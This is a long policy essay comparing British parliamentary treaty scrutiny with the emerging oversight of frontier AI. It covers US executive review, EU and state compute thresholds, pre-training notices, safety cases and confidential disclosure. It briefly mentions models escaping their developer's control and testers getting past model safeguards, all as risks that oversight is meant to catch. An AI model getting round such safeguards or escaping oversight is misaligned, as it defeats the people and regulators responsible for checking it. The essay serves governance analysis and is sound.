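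Anthropic's position is clearer, because after 12 June it needed the government's permission to supply Mythos 5 to anyone the controls covered. That is a form of licensing, whatever officials call it. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the absence of checks. It gives the hypothetical example of a president who grants one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses the other's.

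In its first months, the arrangement was neither clearly voluntary nor clearly binding. The United States had no general requirement to obtain a licence, and it is not clear what would have happened to a company that refused a request. But after June, a developer of a very capable closed model had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Under a conventional licensing system, applicants would at least know what standard they had to meet, and could usually appeal.

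The voluntary form may also protect the arrangement from legal challenge. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new law from Congress. It expects courts would quickly stop any attempt. But someone has to sue first, and a company that has agreed to a request has little to challenge and a strong interest in good relations with the government.

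### Who gained power over whom

The British and American arrangements both began as voluntary executive practices with a fixed number of days, but they put pressure on different people.

| | Ponsonby Rule | 2010 Act | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose decision is under review | Ministers' | Ministers' | A private developer's |
| Who sees the document or model | Parliament and the public | Parliament and the public | Federal officials |
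| Length of review | At least 21 days | At least 21 sitting days, with more after a Commons objection | Up to 30 days |
| Legal effect of an objection | None | Delays ratification | The order provides for no objection |
| Who can end the arrangement | The government of the day | Parliament | The president |

Ponsonby limited his own government's freedom, and the 2010 Act went further by making an objection a legal obstacle. Trump's order places no such limit on the executive. It invites companies to show their models to officials, who can use other powers against those companies, as the Commerce Department did in June. The order gives Congress no new rights, including any right to read the framework.

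This difference probably affects how long each arrangement can last. Britain's parties had a reason to keep the rule because each expected to be in opposition again. An AI developer and the government never change places, so a president has no comparable reason to accept limits on how officials treat developers. American rules on AI have also been easy to reverse. President Biden signed an order on safe AI in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than 15 months later. Baldwin's government similarly withdrew Ponsonby's promise.

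A temporary practice can still be useful to later lawmakers. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads section 3 as ruling out compulsory approval while building the "scaffolding" that a compulsory system would need, above all a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. In Britain, too, Parliament legislated for a procedure that officials already knew how to operate. But the British practice was public throughout, so members of both Houses could see what needed fixing before they wrote it into law. Several bills are already before Congress, and if the American framework stays secret, Congress will have to legislate without knowing how well it worked.

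Britain's timetable would also be far too slow for AI. Parliament waited more than 70 years for routine explanations of treaties and 86 years for its objections to have legal force, while the American government went from a voluntary order to compulsory restrictions on two models in ten days. Emergency action may have to be that fast. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to grant that power by law, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the president's decision.

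Those safeguards would apply to the government, which makes them closer to Ponsonby's idea than anything in the order. Under a rule like his, the administration would have laid its seven-page framework before both houses of Congress in August and waited before using it, with any classified parts going to members in private. Instead, several senators had to write to the administration for basic information about the framework.

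## Which decisions have to be submitted

The 2010 Act covers only some of Britain's international agreements. Section 25 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that is "binding under international law". Ministers have to lay a treaty before Parliament only if the country will become bound by ratification or an equivalent act, such as accession (joining a treaty that other states have already concluded).

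### What falls outside the definition

The largest gap is probably non-binding agreements, often called memoranda of understanding. Jill Barrett, an international lawyer, told a House of Commons committee that a non-binding document can look quite similar to a treaty. The difference is whether the parties intend it to be binding.

Some binding agreements do not have to be submitted to Parliament either. The Act works by delaying ratification, so it does not cover treaties that take effect on signature. It treats an instrument that amends a treaty as a treaty itself, but it does not cover changes that the parties or a joint committee can make without ratification. As originally passed, section 23 also exempted tax treaties, which ministers put into effect through orders under tax legislation, and treaties that overseas territories, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man conclude with the UK's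 authority.

In a March 2026 debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament, Lord Hannay described Britain's decision to join an interim procedure for settling disputes at the World Trade Organization. The procedure requires Britain to accept rulings in its disputes with other members. The Lords International Agreements Committee welcomed the decision but had no part in approving it. Hannay thought ministers were applying the Act only to agreements between two countries, but the Act makes no such distinction. A more likely explanation is that countries join this procedure by sending a notice of support, which section 25 does not count as ratification.

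### When ministers choose the form

Ministers can often choose between a treaty and a memorandum, and their choice determines whether Parliament gets its 21 days. The government used both for its arrangement to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda. The first version, in April 2022, was a memorandum, which ministers did not have to lay before Parliament. In December 2023, after the Supreme Court had ruled the policy unlawful, the two governments signed a treaty instead. The Act applied to the treaty, and in January 2024 the Lords voted against ratifying it. This is the only time the House has voted against a treaty, according to Goldsmith (2025), in *Treaty scrutiny*.

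A more recent example is Britain's arrangement with the United States on medicines, which ministers published on 2 April 2026. Pharmacy Business reports that it commits Britain to spending a larger share of national income on branded medicines, which could raise costs for the National Health Service. Neither the arrangement nor the 2025 trade deal it builds on is legally binding. The Lords committee wrote to the investment minister about the "increasing reliance" on non-binding documents for agreements of political or legal significance.

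The House of Lords International Agreements Committee had already raised this problem in *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster* (2025), which recommended a central registry of significant non-binding instruments and asked the government to send their texts to Parliament. Lord Goldsmith, who chaired the inquiry, told the Lords in the March debate that scrutiny depends on an agreement's form when it should depend on its substance. He cited Commons Library research that found the Home Office frequently uses non-binding arrangements with other countries to remove illegal migrants.

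Baroness Chapman, the minister who replied, said these documents mostly record shared values or plans to cooperate, and that Parliament would not want a constant supply of them. She accepted that some contain important policy, but wanted ministers to treat them like any other statement of existing policy. She also said she did not know how many she had signed in almost two years at the Foreign Office. Her argument against giving every memorandum 21 days of scrutiny is reasonable, but it has less force against a registry, which would record how many each minister had signed.

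The government has also denied that it owes Parliament this information. Hansard (2022) quotes a ministerial letter stating that no constitutional convention had ever existed under which governments "routinely published" non-binding arrangements or submitted them for scrutiny. Yet in 1924 Ponsonby had promised to tell the House about commitments and understandings as well as treaties. Parliament wrote his promise about treaties into the 2010 Act but left out his promise about commitments and understandings.

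A 2022 change to US law requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the texts of "qualifying non-binding instruments" along with binding agreements (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A legislature can therefore ask for a defined group of non-binding documents rather than all of them.

### Britain's agreements on AI

Several of Britain's agreements on AI are outside the Act. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) promises the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, priority access to the company's frontier models. It lasts 36 months and is "voluntary, not legally binding". The same words appear in the government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* and *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*.

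The Act did not require ministers to lay any of the three before Parliament. Making them binding would not have changed this, because a company is not a state, so a contract with a company is not a treaty.

Governments have also signed memoranda with each other. Britain's Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States, which covers AI, is a memorandum with no legal force, according to The European's *UK and U.S unveil landmark tech pact with £250bn investment surge*. Britain also signed a memorandum with Australia on AI safety and security, summarised in the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

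The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, by contrast, is a binding treaty that needs ratification. Britain signed it in September 2024, and the European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In June 2026, a member of the Lords asked when Britain would ratify it, and the minister gave no date (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ministers do not appear to have laid the convention before Parliament, and the Act sets no deadline for doing so. The Act lets members object to a treaty that ministers want to ratify, but gives them no way to bring forward a treaty that ministers have not laid.

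### Before training, internal use or release

A similar rule for AI would need a trigger that a developer could not avoid by describing the same act differently. The duty to notify could apply before a training run, internal deployment or release.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that only a few companies can carry out a large training run, and only once or twice a year, so a regulator would receive few notices. Each run takes months and much of the company's computing power. The developer therefore has a plan and a budget well beforehand, though a notice submitted before the run could only be a forecast.

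Others can test a model once it exists, before the company deploys it internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law published in August 2026, counts internal use as deployment because models used internally can reach dangerous levels of capability before the public has access to them. The group's *The Frontier Scenario* applies the blueprint to a fictional company, which notifies the government 45 days before it intends to start using a new model internally. Federal evaluators then have 30 days to test the model, and if they find nothing, the company may go ahead. A release outside the company needs its own evaluation, but the training run does not need a licence.

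Internal deployment is also the hardest of these events to define, because testing and use overlap. A law could require submission when anyone outside the testing team gets access, but the company decides who belongs to that team. It might be safer to define the event by the work the model does, and require submission before it writes code for the company's own systems or runs the company's experiments.

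Release is the easiest event for outsiders to see. Customers, journalists and competitors would all notice a new product, so a developer could hardly deny a wide release. Executive Order 14409 uses release to trusted partners as its trigger. A trigger at release, however, does not cover a developer's internal use of a model.

A law can use more than one of these triggers, with different consequences for each. Before training, a developer could file a short notice so that the reviewer knows what to expect. This need not delay anything, and a waiting period could apply only once there is a model to test. This would burden a developer much less than the three licences that ControlAI proposes.

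### What a compute threshold measures

The law must also separate frontier models from the many smaller ones. Lawmakers have used the amount of computation as a substitute for capability because, as Belfield points out, developers often discover what a model can do only after training, or even after deployment. They can estimate the computation beforehand with a standard rule of thumb, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data.

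The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so needs extra safeguards, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of the states' threshold.

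Americans for Responsible Innovation would combine a 10^26 FLOP threshold with a requirement that the developer spent at least $100 million on training models in the past year, to cover only a handful of well-funded developers. A company can apply both tests from its own records, without waiting for an official to decide whether it is covered. A developer cannot reduce the computation in a planned run without changing the run, whereas ministers can turn a treaty into a memorandum by rewording it.

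Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will, whichever comes first. Companies usually reserve chips long before a large training run, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and perhaps before it begins. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the rules on AI models became enforceable a year later, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports.

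Notification does not start a waiting period, so the developer can begin or continue the run on the day it gives notice. An equivalent rule for treaties would require ministers to lay a treaty before Parliament but let them ratify it the same day.

A model above the EU's computation threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Parliament has no comparable power to treat an important memorandum as a treaty.

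### How a model can stay below the threshold

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a very capable model without crossing a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model (train it further for particular purposes), reuse components of existing models, or enlarge a trained model instead of starting again. The developer can also run more computation when people use the model, for example by having it reason for longer or attempt each problem many times.

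Suppose a company wants a model that would take 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train from scratch. It could instead extend an open-weight model that another developer had trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or train a small model and rely on repeated attempts. A small model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, would take about 10^24 FLOP (six times parameters times tokens).

| Route | Company's own training compute (FLOP) | Including the earlier model (FLOP) | Own compute above 10^25? | Own compute above 10^26? |
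|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Extend an existing model | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Train a small model and use repeated attempts | 10^24 | 10^24 | No | No |

The extended model is above both thresholds if the law includes the earlier developer's computation, but well below the American one if the law counts only the company's own. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a rough test, under which a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. A third of 9 × 10^25 is 3 × 10^25, so this company, at 2 × 10^25, would probably not have to notify anyone, although its own training computation is twice the EU threshold.

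No method of counting training computation would catch the small model. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, which is 10^11 FLOP per token for this one. If it makes 500 attempts at a problem, each 2,000 tokens long, it produces a million tokens and uses 10^17 FLOP. The company saved about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP on training, so it could answer around 1.1 billion problems this way before using up the saving. This ignores the computation the larger model would have needed to answer the same problems.

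The hundredfold reduction is based on Ansari's example of a capability that normally needs 10^26 FLOP of training but may need only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts at each task. It would not hold for every task, because repeated attempts help most when someone can check which answer is right, as with a computer program that either runs or fails. With open weights, the user decides how many attempts to make, so the developer could not report the computation used for those attempts even if the law required it.

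Thresholds also go out of date, and can become either too low or too high. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no training run had yet reached 10^26 FLOP, but that a run of 2 × 10^29 might be possible by 2030. If many companies could afford 10^26 by then, lawmakers would have to raise the threshold to keep it at the frontier. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that better algorithms may let models trained with less compute match today's frontier, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Its blueprint would have the regulator review the number on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. Ansari argues that thresholds still help identify models that deserve a closer look, but cannot be the whole system. On that view, the regulator also needs a power like the Commission's to designate models below the threshold.

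### From notice to prior approval

Belfield's proposal, dated 2024 but posted online in July 2025, would gradually tighten what companies must do before training. At first, a company would only have to tell the government that it planned a frontier run. Later, as models became more capable, it would have to submit a risk assessment before starting. The assessment might be a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators prepare. Outside assessors could comment on the assessment or carry it out themselves.

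Eventually the company might need the regulator's approval, as it would for a rocket launch or some high-risk biological experiments. If the regulator were not satisfied that the risks were low enough, the training run should not go ahead. Ponsonby's practice for treaties resembled the notice stage, though it also included a waiting period. He rejected a requirement for affirmative approval, which would be the final stage here.

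Belfield argues that the extra work would be small because companies already plan these runs carefully and assess their risks. This is convincing for the notice and, to a lesser extent, for the risk assessment. Approval is a bigger step because the regulator could stop a multibillion-dollar run because of a forecast. Moving in stages would at least let the regulator compare several years of forecasts with the resulting models before it had to use forecasts to refuse permission.

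A notice requirement also needs a way to detect unreported runs, because training takes place inside private data centres, whereas ratification is public. Belfield suggests that auditors receive anonymised reports on how the largest centres use their chips. Auditors could also send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported run. The check would not reveal the content of the chip's work to the auditor. Companies that refused to take part could lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

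### When an update counts as a new decision

Belfield's system assumes a small number of separate training runs, each with a clear beginning. But developers keep changing models after the main run. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust their models and the surrounding software, and users find new ways to use them. They recommend a new review after a major change, such as a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring for smaller changes.

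The 2010 Act similarly counts an instrument that amends a treaty as a treaty, but not a routine decision made under one. AI law would need its own test of what is major, and the simplest to apply is the amount of additional computation. The Commission's one-third test already uses this measure for companies that modify other developers' models. But when the original developer continues work on its own model, the same guidelines treat the result as the same model, so an update would not normally need another notification.

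A test based on computation would have to add updates together. If a developer made one update a month, each using 5 per cent of the original training computation, no single update would come near a third, but the total would reach 35 per cent after seven months. The law should therefore measure change since the last review, or a developer could avoid review indefinitely by making small updates.

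Some important changes need almost no computation. A developer might remove a safeguard, connect the model to a company's payment system or publish its parameters. A law could list acts like these and require developers to report them, however little computation they use. The Frontier Scenario includes a similar rule, which gives its fictional company four business days to report when it hands much of its evaluation work to an AI system and human review falls as a result.

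If the developer alone decides whether a change is major, it has much the same freedom as a minister choosing between a treaty and a memorandum. The reviewer could have the power to call in an unsubmitted update, but it would first have to know that the update existed. A short log of every change, open to the reviewer, would serve the same purpose as the registry that the Lords committee wants for non-binding agreements.

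## What the reviewer is shown

When ministers lay a treaty before Parliament, they provide the final text and an explanatory memorandum. They must also publish the text, so anyone outside government can read the exact words that will bind the country.

### The explanatory memorandum

Section 24 of the 2010 Act requires the memorandum to explain the treaty's provisions and the government's reasons for seeking ratification. It can also cover "such other matters as the Minister considers appropriate". The minister is responsible for the memorandum, and officials in the department leading on the treaty normally write it, so the explanation Parliament receives comes from the government that wants to ratify the treaty.

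The Act does not require ministers to estimate what the treaty will cost, list what they asked for and failed to get, or set out the case against ratification. A committee that wants this information has to get it from outside witnesses or by questioning ministers. The Act also sets no penalty for a thin or one-sided memorandum.

A one-sided memorandum does limited damage because the treaty comes with it. If officials describe a clause too generously, a lawyer or an opposition MP can check their description against the wording. Readers may still disagree about how a tribunal would interpret the clause.

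A frontier model has no equivalent of a treaty's text. It consists of a huge set of numbers, and nobody can tell everything the model will do by reading them. Even when a developer publishes the numbers as open weights, outsiders have to run tests to learn how the model behaves. A reviewer who could not run such tests would depend on the developer's account, like a parliamentarian given the memorandum but not the treaty.

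### A plan before training

Before a training run, the reviewer can see only a plan. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their models at each stage, including before and during training where appropriate, and to be open about how they did so. They could withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they would still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

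Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* describes what these promises could mean in practice. It lists eight kinds of information that a company could share before a frontier training run, publicly or only with trusted bodies.

| Information | Use to a reviewer | Main objection to publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Testers can be ready when training ends | Competitors could work out release dates |
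| Expected computation | Shows whether the run will cross a legal threshold | Competitors could estimate costs and performance |
| Description of the training data | Suggests likely abilities, for example in biology | Good datasets are valuable trade secrets |
| Expected capability and risk level | Gives a forecast to compare with the finished model | Competitors could estimate performance |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Shows whether the company would notice a surprise | Details could expose security weaknesses |
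| Location, ownership, power source and capacity of the computers | Shows where large runs take place and who is responsible | Could reveal costs or help an attacker pick a target |
| Physical, staff and computer security | Shows how well the company protects the model from theft | Could show attackers where to look |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Shows how serious the testing is likely to be | Few, since companies usually publish this after training |

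For most commercially sensitive items, the paper says only that someone must weigh the drawbacks of publication against the benefits. It is more definite about security, suggesting that a company could state publicly that its protection is good enough to meet its commitments, and privately tell the government which of the research organisation RAND's five security levels it has reached.

Some of the information may also be less secret than companies suppose. The paper argues that the largest computing sites will become easier to identify, because a site that uses a gigawatt of power makes economic sense only for frontier training. Satellite images can show gas turbines or a connection to a nearby power station.

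Companies would already have all this information, so objecting to the paperwork is weak. A stronger objection is that a forecast may be wrong, and the paper acknowledges that training can produce surprises.

Testing arrangements may be the most useful item on the list, because the company controls them and outsiders can check them later. If a developer says before training that an outside group will have eight weeks to test the finished model, and the group gets only two, the reviewer can ask why. The closest equivalent in treaty review is the statement of negotiating objectives that ministers publish before trade talks, which Parliament can compare with the final agreement.

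### Test results and the safety case

After training, the developer can show the reviewer how the model performed in tests. A score alone does not settle whether release would be safe. A model might answer most questions in a virology exam correctly, for example, without being much help to someone trying to grow a virus.

A safety case is a structured argument that a run or release is acceptably safe, and it connects the results to the decision. Its main claim covers a particular use in a particular setting. Narrower claims, each with its own evidence and assumptions, should together be enough to establish the main one.

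Suppose a developer claims that offering a model as an online service would not significantly help anyone make a biological weapon. Its safety case might look like this:

- The model's safeguards block dangerous requests. The evidence is a report from experts whom the company hired to get past them.
- The company would notice repeated attempts to get past the safeguards. The evidence is a trial in which staff made such attempts without warning the monitoring team.
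- Nobody could steal the model and remove the safeguards. The evidence is an outside security inspection.

A reviewer can question each part. If the experts had only three days, the first claim is weaker, and so is the main claim. The argument would fail if the company published the model's parameters, because users could then remove the safeguards. That release would need a different safety case, perhaps one showing that the model could not give much help even without safeguards.

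This makes a safety case more useful than a list of scores, but it has the same weakness as an explanatory memorandum, because the developer who writes it has a reason to leave out doubts. A reviewer who receives the argument without the evidence can find gaps in the reasoning but cannot tell whether the experts' report is accurate.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Illinois law takes effect on the same day, but many of its duties begin in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

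The main document for the public is a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires every frontier developer to include basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

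These laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer could publish a complete report without discussing harms outside this definition, such as mass unemployment.

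The reports' content also depends on the developer's choices. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any specific test. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce risks, but they write it themselves, so the reports can summarise very different amounts of testing.

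All three states require the transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. As with notification under the EU's AI Act, no waiting period follows, so a developer can publish the report and release the model at the same time.

The laws treat a model as deployed once its developer lets a third party use, change or copy it, or build it into other programs. A limited launch to selected customers would normally count, so the report would be due then, even if a wider release came later. Using the model inside the company, or giving it to outsiders mainly to evaluate or develop it, does not count.

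The European Union has a stricter rule on timing for companies that follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary. The report covers how the company identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The code is voluntary, and companies can meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

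The code also asks signatories to justify why they consider the remaining risks acceptable, so the Model Report comes closer to a safety case than anything the states require. But a signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly supplies an interim version with its main reasons for going ahead. And the code sets no waiting period after delivery, so the AI Office might receive the report only hours before release.

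| Document | Where | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company disclosure statement | New York, Illinois | State regulator | Before a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model |
| Frontier AI framework | All three states | The public | Kept up to date; major changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All three states | The public | Before release or at the same time |
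| Summaries of risks from internal use | All three states | State regulator, in confidence | Every three months or on another schedule |
| Independent audit report | Illinois | The developer; redacted version for the public and officials | Every year from 2028 |
| Model Report | EU code | AI Office | Before release, with a short extension in some cases |

The company disclosure statement is the only item in the table that a state requires before development, but it contains almost nothing about the model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, which would not tell a regulator that a training run was planned. Adding Belfield's eight items to this statement, and requiring an update before each frontier run, would give New York and Illinois a pre-training notice without a new system.

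The rule on changes to a framework leaves another gap. A developer has 30 days after a major change to publish the new version and justify it, so it could weaken a safety commitment, release a model under the weaker version and publish the change a few weeks later. The transparency report might reveal the change, but the law does not require the developer to publish the new framework before releasing the model.

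Summaries of risks from internal use can also arrive after the use has begun, because neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to submit one before it starts using a new model internally. Under California's law, the developer can replace the usual three-month schedule with another reasonable one if it tells the state in writing. In New York, the regulator has to agree to any alternative.

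The state laws have a different purpose from treaty review, which partly explains the timing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain the means to check their claims. A report published on release day can serve this purpose well, since lawmakers can compare several companies' reports before writing a stricter rule, but it cannot help anyone who wants to object to that release.

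These laws are tougher than the 2010 Act on misleading statements. They forbid a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. In New York, a large developer that breaks this rule faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A minister who lays a misleading memorandum faces questions in Parliament, but no fine under the Act.

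### Good reasons for secrecy

Developers and governments have legitimate reasons to keep some of this material private. A company that has spent years assembling training data would lose its advantage if rivals could copy its methods. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help attackers, especially before the company has fixed the problem.

Tests may also need to be kept confidential. A government's test of whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon may itself contain weapons secrets. Even if a test contains nothing classified, developers who knew the questions in advance could train models to pass without making them safer. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors protect their criteria from gaming while making their procedures transparent wherever feasible.

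Treaties raise fewer of these problems. Ministers often keep negotiating papers secret, but publishing the final treaty normally doesn't endanger the public. It also usually does little harm to the other state, which already has the text. Copying the treaty rule directly and requiring a developer to publish everything it gives the reviewer would probably make some models more dangerous. It would also give companies a reason to write less down.

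But companies can also benefit from claiming secrecy. Belfield's paper notes an allegation that companies keep their training data secret because disclosure could reveal copyrighted material and help people sue them. Brundage and colleagues warn that outsiders who rely on public information cannot tell whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. Under the state laws, the developer makes the first decision about what to redact from its published documents. It can redact where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years, but California and New York do not require it to send that version to the regulator.

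Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an independent auditor examines a large developer's compliance each year and can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive papers on the developer's premises without taking notes. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

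The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends state officials a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider to see the complete evidence. The audit could reveal that the developer had misused its power to redact, but it is annual and may come long after a model's release.

### Public, confidential or both

Full publication gives a legislature the most independence. Members can read the document themselves, ask any expert about it and quote it in a debate without permission. They can also compare one developer's report with another's, and voters can judge whether their representatives missed something. However, a published document can contain only what is safe for everyone to read.

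If the developer files only with a regulator, the regulator can see more, including weaknesses that the developer has not fixed, but legislators can do little except ask the regulator whether it is satisfied. California's law, for example, exempts internal-use summaries from public records requests and limits access to staff with a specific need to know. It lets officials send reports of serious incidents to the Legislature but does not mention sending these summaries. From 2027, members are sure to receive only an annual report of anonymised and combined information about incidents that officials have reviewed. They could use it to improve the law, but not to question one company's decision to use a new model internally.

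New York gives its regulator more freedom to share the summaries with "other governmental entities", though the law does not specify whether these include the legislature. The regulator's annual report, which starts in 2028, can include recommended changes to the law and goes to the governor and to eight legislative leaders and committee members from both parties. The unpublished White House framework is a more extreme case, because legislators cannot even read the rules officials are applying.

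A public summary with a confidential annex would combine some of the advantages of both. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for audits, with a redacted report for outsiders and the full version for the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. For legislative review, a small committee could read the annex in private while the whole chamber debated the summary. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament already does something like this for the intelligence agencies, examining secret material and publishing reports with sensitive passages removed.

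This arrangement depends on the summary being accurate. A regulator or auditor who had read both versions would need to confirm to the committee that the public one left out nothing that would change a reader's conclusion. The summary should also state how thoroughly the developer's claims had been checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, ranging from heavy reliance on the company's own information to an examination deep enough to rule out significant deception. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, so even a summary that reported no problems could not fully rule out that the company had misled its auditor.

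The law could also specify in advance which facts must be public. These might include whether the model had crossed a risk threshold, who tested it and for how long, whether any tester advised against release, and what form the release would take. The annex would hold the details that someone could misuse. For example, if testers had found a way to make a model help with cyberattacks, the public summary would include that finding and whether the company had fixed the problem, and the annex would describe the method. Members could then decide whether to object without learning the method.

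Both parts would also need to identify the exact version of the model that testers examined. Parliament can assume that the treaty it reads is the one ministers will ratify, whereas a developer may keep adjusting a model until the day of release. The developer could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters, a short code that would almost certainly change if any of them did. That would show whether the released model was the one in the report. The fingerprint would not cover separate safeguards, such as filters on users' requests, so the developer would have to record changes to those in another way.

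## Who reviews, and how long it takes

Ministers lay about 35 treaties a year before the House of Commons. The UK Parliament's list, *Treaties subject to the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, records 316 from June 2017 to July 2026, including a few laid twice. They range from a hundred-year partnership with Ukraine to an agreement with Oman on jobs for officials' spouses. Parliament could not study them all in depth, so someone has to decide which ones deserve it.

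### The Lords committee and the gap in the Commons

The House of Lords set up its International Agreements Committee in 2020, after Britain left the EU. It is the only body in Parliament dedicated to treaties, according to Goldsmith, who chaired it until January 2026. Members meet weekly and sometimes twice a week, and a secretariat and legal advisers do much of the reading and drafting.

The committee analyses important treaties in detail and draws them to the "special attention" of the House. It gives the rest a brief factual summary. According to UK Parliament's lists, the committee had considered 128 treaties by the end of June 2025 and drawn special attention to 21 of them, about one in six.

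Sorting lets the committee deal with routine treaties quickly. In March 2026 it considered a prisoner transfer agreement with Italy seven days after ministers laid it. The agreement to transfer sovereignty over the Chagos Islands to Mauritius took 33 days in 2025, and the asylum treaty with Rwanda took 41 days, including Christmas.

| Stage | Treaties | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers laid the treaty before the Commons | 316 | June 2017 to July 2026 |
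| Lords committee considered it | 156 | January 2021 to July 2026 |
| Lords committee drew special attention to it | 21 | January 2021 to June 2025 |
| Lords committee called for a debate | 11 | January 2021 to January 2026 |
| Lords debated it in the main chamber | 12 | October 2018 to June 2025 |
| Commons debated it under the 2010 Act procedure | 1 | Up to February 2026 |
| Commons held a general debate on it | 8 | Up to July 2026 |

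The Lords figure leaves out debates in Grand Committee, a smaller forum that the Lords used for the India trade agreement. UK Parliament's *General debate (House of Commons) Business items* lists the Commons general debates, which have no procedural effect on a treaty. The Gibraltar debate was on 8 July 2026, six days before ministers laid the agreement before Parliament.

The Commons has no equivalent committee. Any of its select committees can open an inquiry into a treaty that falls within its subject, and seven had done so in some way by January 2024, according to UK Parliament. One of the seven, the International Trade Committee, has been replaced by the Business and Trade Committee. Lord Fox, a former member of the Lords committee, said in the March 2026 debate that the Business and Trade Committee has too many other subjects to concentrate on trade in the same way.

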